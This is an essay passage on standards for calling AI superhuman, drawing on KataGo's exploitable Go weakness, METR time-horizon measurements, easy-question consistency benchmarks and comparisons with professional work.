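4. It wins even against such tactics, as chess programs do.

The scheme's author calls the second stage "superhuman" and asks whether the third should count as well. KataGo reached the third stage in 2022 by this scheme.

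A program can enter this stage without changing, because the difference between the second and third stages depends partly on what people know. KataGo had the same weakness before anyone discovered it. For the same reason, nobody can be sure that a program has reached the fourth stage, though Lee Sedol presumably thought that Go programs already had.

Someone in the same discussion suggested reporting two players for each program: the highest-ranked person it beats more than 40% of the time, and the lowest-ranked person who beats it more than 60% of the time. For the 2022 version of KataGo, the first would be the best player in the world and the second would be Pelrine or someone weaker. For a top chess program playing without a handicap, probably no one would qualify as the second. Reporting both players is more informative than a single label, and it doesn't require people to agree on what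 "superhuman" means.

### Losing by chance and losing on demand

Leela's loss to Tang differs from KataGo's losses to Pelrine because Pelrine could beat KataGo nearly every time, while there is no sign that Tang could beat Leela again at will. Tang won only one of 44 games, after Leela blundered by moving too fast. Lichess estimates that a quarter of a second of thinking time would have prevented the blunder.

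A machine's ordinary win rate is its average win rate against the strategies people normally use. Its worst-case win rate is its lowest win rate against any strategy an opponent could actually carry out. If a machine loses only by chance, the two rates are similar. KataGo's ordinary win rate against people was close to 100%, but its worst-case rate was below 10%.

Ordinary results are almost no guide to the worst case. If large rings of stones appear in fewer than one game in 1,000, KataGo loses less than 0.1% of its normal games by misjudging them, too few for anyone to notice in its rating. The weakness matters only when an opponent sets out to create a ring.

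A few rematches can usually tell the two kinds of loss apart. A machine with a 1% chance of losing each game would lose three in a row to the same person about once in a million attempts. If a moderately good player wins three in a row, the player has almost certainly found a weakness. (This assumes that the machine's play varies. A program that always makes the same moves can lose the same game repeatedly, so a single lucky win becomes a reliable one.)

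A driver who chooses the road can also beat cruise control at will, by picking a hill too steep for the car's current gear and shifting down.

Any program that plays imperfectly has some weakness in principle, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge about Go, so the test should be whether people can find a winning strategy and carry it out. Tseng and colleagues use a similar test, calling a program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid. Such a program could still lose to a stronger one, or to a strategy too complicated for any person to learn.

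Two programs that look equally strong can differ in how well they resist attack. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes agents for a digital card game that were closely matched when they played each other. When each faced an opponent trained specifically to beat it, their results differed by 28 points. Only one such opponent was trained per agent, so the exact gap may not be reliable. Measuring the small difference in ordinary strength took many games, because the margin of error after 1,000 games was still about three percentage points.

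## What present general AI systems win and lose

KataGo can only play Go, but the leading AI systems of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 series, can write software, prove theorems and describe photographs. It therefore makes sense to judge them by the two general standards. They do far better than people at some tasks and surprisingly badly at others.

### Open problems in mathematics

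Present general AI systems are probably best at mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, before turning to the simple things that AI systems get wrong. The hypothesis has far-reaching consequences for prime numbers. Genewein and colleagues list several other results, including a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns quantum speed-ups, and a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid pushed by an outside force, can blow up in a finite time.

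The largest batch came from OpenAI, which posted 722 manuscripts on October 6, 2026, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reported that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reported that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

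So the model made progress on about 9% of the problems. That would be a dreadful mark in an exam, but an open problem is one that nobody has solved, so a failure only leaves the model level with everyone else. Even the never-lose standard permits such ties. Each problem the model solved, on the other hand, is a win over every specialist who had tried it. (Some of the more obscure problems may not have attracted many specialists.)

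On this evidence, someone who accepts the single-domain standard could reasonably call the model superintelligent at proving theorems. It is less clearly superhuman at mathematics as a whole, because mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, and a count of solved problems doesn't measure that.

### What a 27-hour time horizon means

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it, not the time the AI takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then runs each AI system six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified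 form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the task's length in human time and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, and *h* is the system's 50% time horizon.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. They found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure.

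Few employers would leave a system alone with a week's work if it succeeded only half the time. The 2025 paper also reports horizons at an 80% success rate, which are roughly five times shorter. If the same ratio holds for a system with a 27-hour horizon, *b* is about 0.86, and the curve gives the following values.

| Success rate required | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
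| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | about 2 hours |
| 99% | about 8 minutes |

The last row, a 99% horizon of eight minutes, is little more than a guess. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. The curve itself is also a problem at that length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. The 99% horizon could therefore be several times longer or shorter than eight minutes. Either way, "27 hours" does not mean that the system can be trusted with every shorter task.

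The 50% figure also combines how many tasks a model can do with how often it succeeds at each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, the only tasks where trying again would help.

People fail at long tasks too, so an AI that fails half the time doesn't necessarily lose to people half the time. METR mostly calculates a task's length from successful human attempts. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts lengthens AI horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time barely changed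 in any version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon.

Measurements near the top of the range are especially noisy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but decided by March that this was much too conservative because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The 27-hour horizon measured in November came from different tasks, so although it looks close to the January prediction, it isn't good evidence of whether Cotra was right in January or in March.

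The human in this comparison is skilled but new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. An experienced employee who knows the code would be faster, and so harder for an AI system to beat. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

The same generation of systems still makes mistakes on questions that most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on 544 such questions. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

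The questions come in 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has one original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout. This let Kelly and colleagues check whether a model that got a question right would do so again, and whether it could also answer a variation of it.

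| What counts as success | Score of the top five models |
|---|---|
| The right answer on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| The right answer at least once, with several tries | 100% |
| The right answer every time, across repeats and variations | 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8% |

In the middle row, the top five models can answer all of the questions, but they don't do it every time. In the terms used for games, their losses are more often due to chance than the kind that can be produced on demand. For the weakest of the 18 models, the share of questions it could answer when given several tries was 80 percentage points higher than the share it answered consistently.

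Not all AI errors are like this. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests models on questions about how land has changed, using satellite images that span four decades. Each model attempted 226 of the questions three times.

| Model | Right all three times | Right once or twice | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 13 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 190 | 20 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93 | 83 | 50 |
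| GPT-6 Luna | 42 | 100 | 84 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave 76 wrong answers, 60 of them on the 20 questions it never got right, so asking it again would not have helped much. GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model here, was unpredictable on nearly half the questions. Whether it helps to repeat a question therefore depends on which kind of error the model tends to make.

The average of 85.8% on easy questions is weak evidence of how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues were looking for questions that AI gets wrong. They kept a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 answered it incorrectly at least once in four tries. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about images, follows the principle that researchers should establish what people can solve without reference to how models do. It also found consistent weaknesses in the models'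 perception, which suggests that the way Kelly and colleagues chose their questions doesn't fully explain the failures they found.

People would also make a few careless mistakes if they had to answer 544 questions about mugs and neon signs several times over. A fair comparison would therefore use the error rates of both the model and the person. A model that is right 98% of the time might do better than a bored person on some of these questions.

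Even so, these results make it hard to argue that present systems meet the never-lose standard. When a model miscounts the mugs in a picture, a person looking at the same picture can give a better answer, so the model isn't efficient relative to that person. The win-most standard allows a few losses, and miscounting mugs is a trivial one, but a great many jobs involve visual perception, and errors in it accounted for 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded.

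### Comparisons with people at work

Professional work is a better test of "virtually all domains" than puzzles, but it is harder to score. In OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark first published in 2025, experts in an occupation compare two pieces of work for the same assignment, one by a model and one by a human professional. They judge which is better, or whether the two are about equally good, without knowing which is the model's.

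The treatment of ties can decide the headline. Take a model that wins 40 comparisons out of 100, ties 15 and loses 45.

| Scoring rule | Model's score |
|---|---|
| Count only wins | 40% |
| Count a tie as half a win | 47.5% |
| Count wins and ties together | 55% |

A company could truthfully announce that this model matches or beats professionals more than half the time, even though it loses more often than it wins. Ties are acceptable under the never-lose standard, so the third rule suits it best, but the score would have to be close to 100%. The win-most standard requires the model to be better, so ties shouldn't count as wins. An average also hides where the losses are. A model that scores 55% overall might win nearly every comparison in one occupation and almost none in another. Each comparison is also against one competent professional, not the best in the field.

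A fixed standard avoids the problem of ties. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models that rank highest on Epoch's index of general capabilities, so a high average on benchmarks didn't guarantee acceptable work. However, Epoch is only one small employer, and its standard may be stricter than most.

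METR found a similar gap when it tried tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Some companies now measure time horizons on their own employees' work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these figures with METR-style horizons estimated from the models' general benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates are extrapolations, which may explain part of the difference. But METR also describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, with clear instructions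 and results that a program can check. It has found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

Designing better machines is the task that matters most for Good's intelligence explosion. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. METR still thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain.

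### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that it is wrong to conclude from a silly mistake that a system isn't really intelligent, or from a brilliant success that it has general intelligence.

"Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence" defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when the range of goals and environments is broader. The paper argues that no one can rank all intelligent beings on one scale, because there are so many goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them. It calls human intelligence "familiar" because we are used to its pattern of strengths and weaknesses. It calls AI's intelligence "strange" because it can combine superhuman insight with mistakes that hardly any person would make.

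Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of an image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle. No human would make that mistake, but people fall for optical illusions, which would look ridiculous to a being that didn't, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. If intelligence were a single quantity, the classifier's mistake might show that it was nowhere near our level. They also cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers fooled by subtly altered images were responding consistently to features that people can't see.

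The same argument applies to AI's successes. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, a high score may go along with other abilities, but there is no reason to expect the same connection in a system that works so differently. Similarly, proving an open conjecture doesn't show that a model can run a shop.

This seems right about single results, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel specify that errors prove little "on their own". But when 73% of the errors across 18 models involve visual perception, a sceptic can fairly infer that the models are weak at visual perception, though not that they lack general intelligence.

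Their view, however, makes outstanding general ability about as hard to establish as to disprove. If a few tests can't show it, only a broad set can, and they think any way of weighting a broad set is arbitrary. They largely accept this, and propose giving up the usual sequence of narrow AI, human-level AI and superintelligence.

Someone who holds the never-lose standard can accept this argument but can't use it to excuse a system's weak spots. The standard compares humans and machines task by task, so human weakness at optical illusions doesn't make up for a machine's weakness at counting mugs. The argument is still a reason not to decide that a system has lost a task because of one mistake, since a model that miscounts once in 50 pictures is better than a person who miscounts once in 20.

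The win-most standard fits strange intelligence better, since it tolerates odd failures as long as they are few or trivial. But present systems don't yet meet that standard across "virtually all domains". Results in mathematics and programming don't show how a system does in other domains, and where people have looked, at perception and at work that needs judgement, the systems often fall short. Present systems come closest to meeting Bostrom's loosest wording, which requires them to greatly outperform the best human minds in "many very general cognitive domains". Mathematics is arguably one such domain and programming is perhaps another, but two are too few to count as "many".

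### Whether the weak spots will last

The main argument that jagged abilities are a passing stage is that the weak areas have improved quickly. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing AI tests, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR has also found similar exponential trends outside software, though from different starting points. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

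If the trends continue, even a domain where AI is far behind may soon reach the level it has in software today. Suppose the AI horizon in some domain is now 100 times shorter than in software. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach today's software level in about two years. At the older rate of doubling every seven months, it will take almost four. AI will have improved at software by then, so its abilities will still be uneven. But a system is jagged, in the sense that matters here, only if it is below the human level at something, and AI could eventually pass that level in every domain even if some domains always lag behind others.

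Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect the weak spots to last. As long as AI has a different architecture from the brain, they argue, people will probably keep some strengths that machines lack, even if the machines are extremely good at most of what professors and students are proud of. This argument shows that the pattern of abilities will probably differ from ours, but not that any of them must stay below ours. Chess programs also work very differently from human players, and people no longer find positions or tactics that reliably beat the best of them. (KataGo is an example on the other side.)

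A stronger argument is that training may keep widening the gap between AI's performance on tasks developers can easily check and its performance on other tasks. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many solutions and learns from the ones that work. This is easiest when a program can check the answer at once. It is much harder for choosing a research direction, since it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. Naam's comparison is consistent with this argument, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted.

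Visual perception may be hard to improve for another reason. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers is a common way to improve results, but Kelly and colleagues found that it helped far less with images than with text and symbols. Longer reasoning presumably does little for a model that has already misread the picture. Better training on images could still fix this.

It will be hard to tell from tests alone whether the weak spots are disappearing. People who look for questions that AI gets wrong will keep finding some, even if such questions become very rare, so another example doesn't show that nothing has changed. Answers also can't be scored automatically in the areas where progress matters most for the argument. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.
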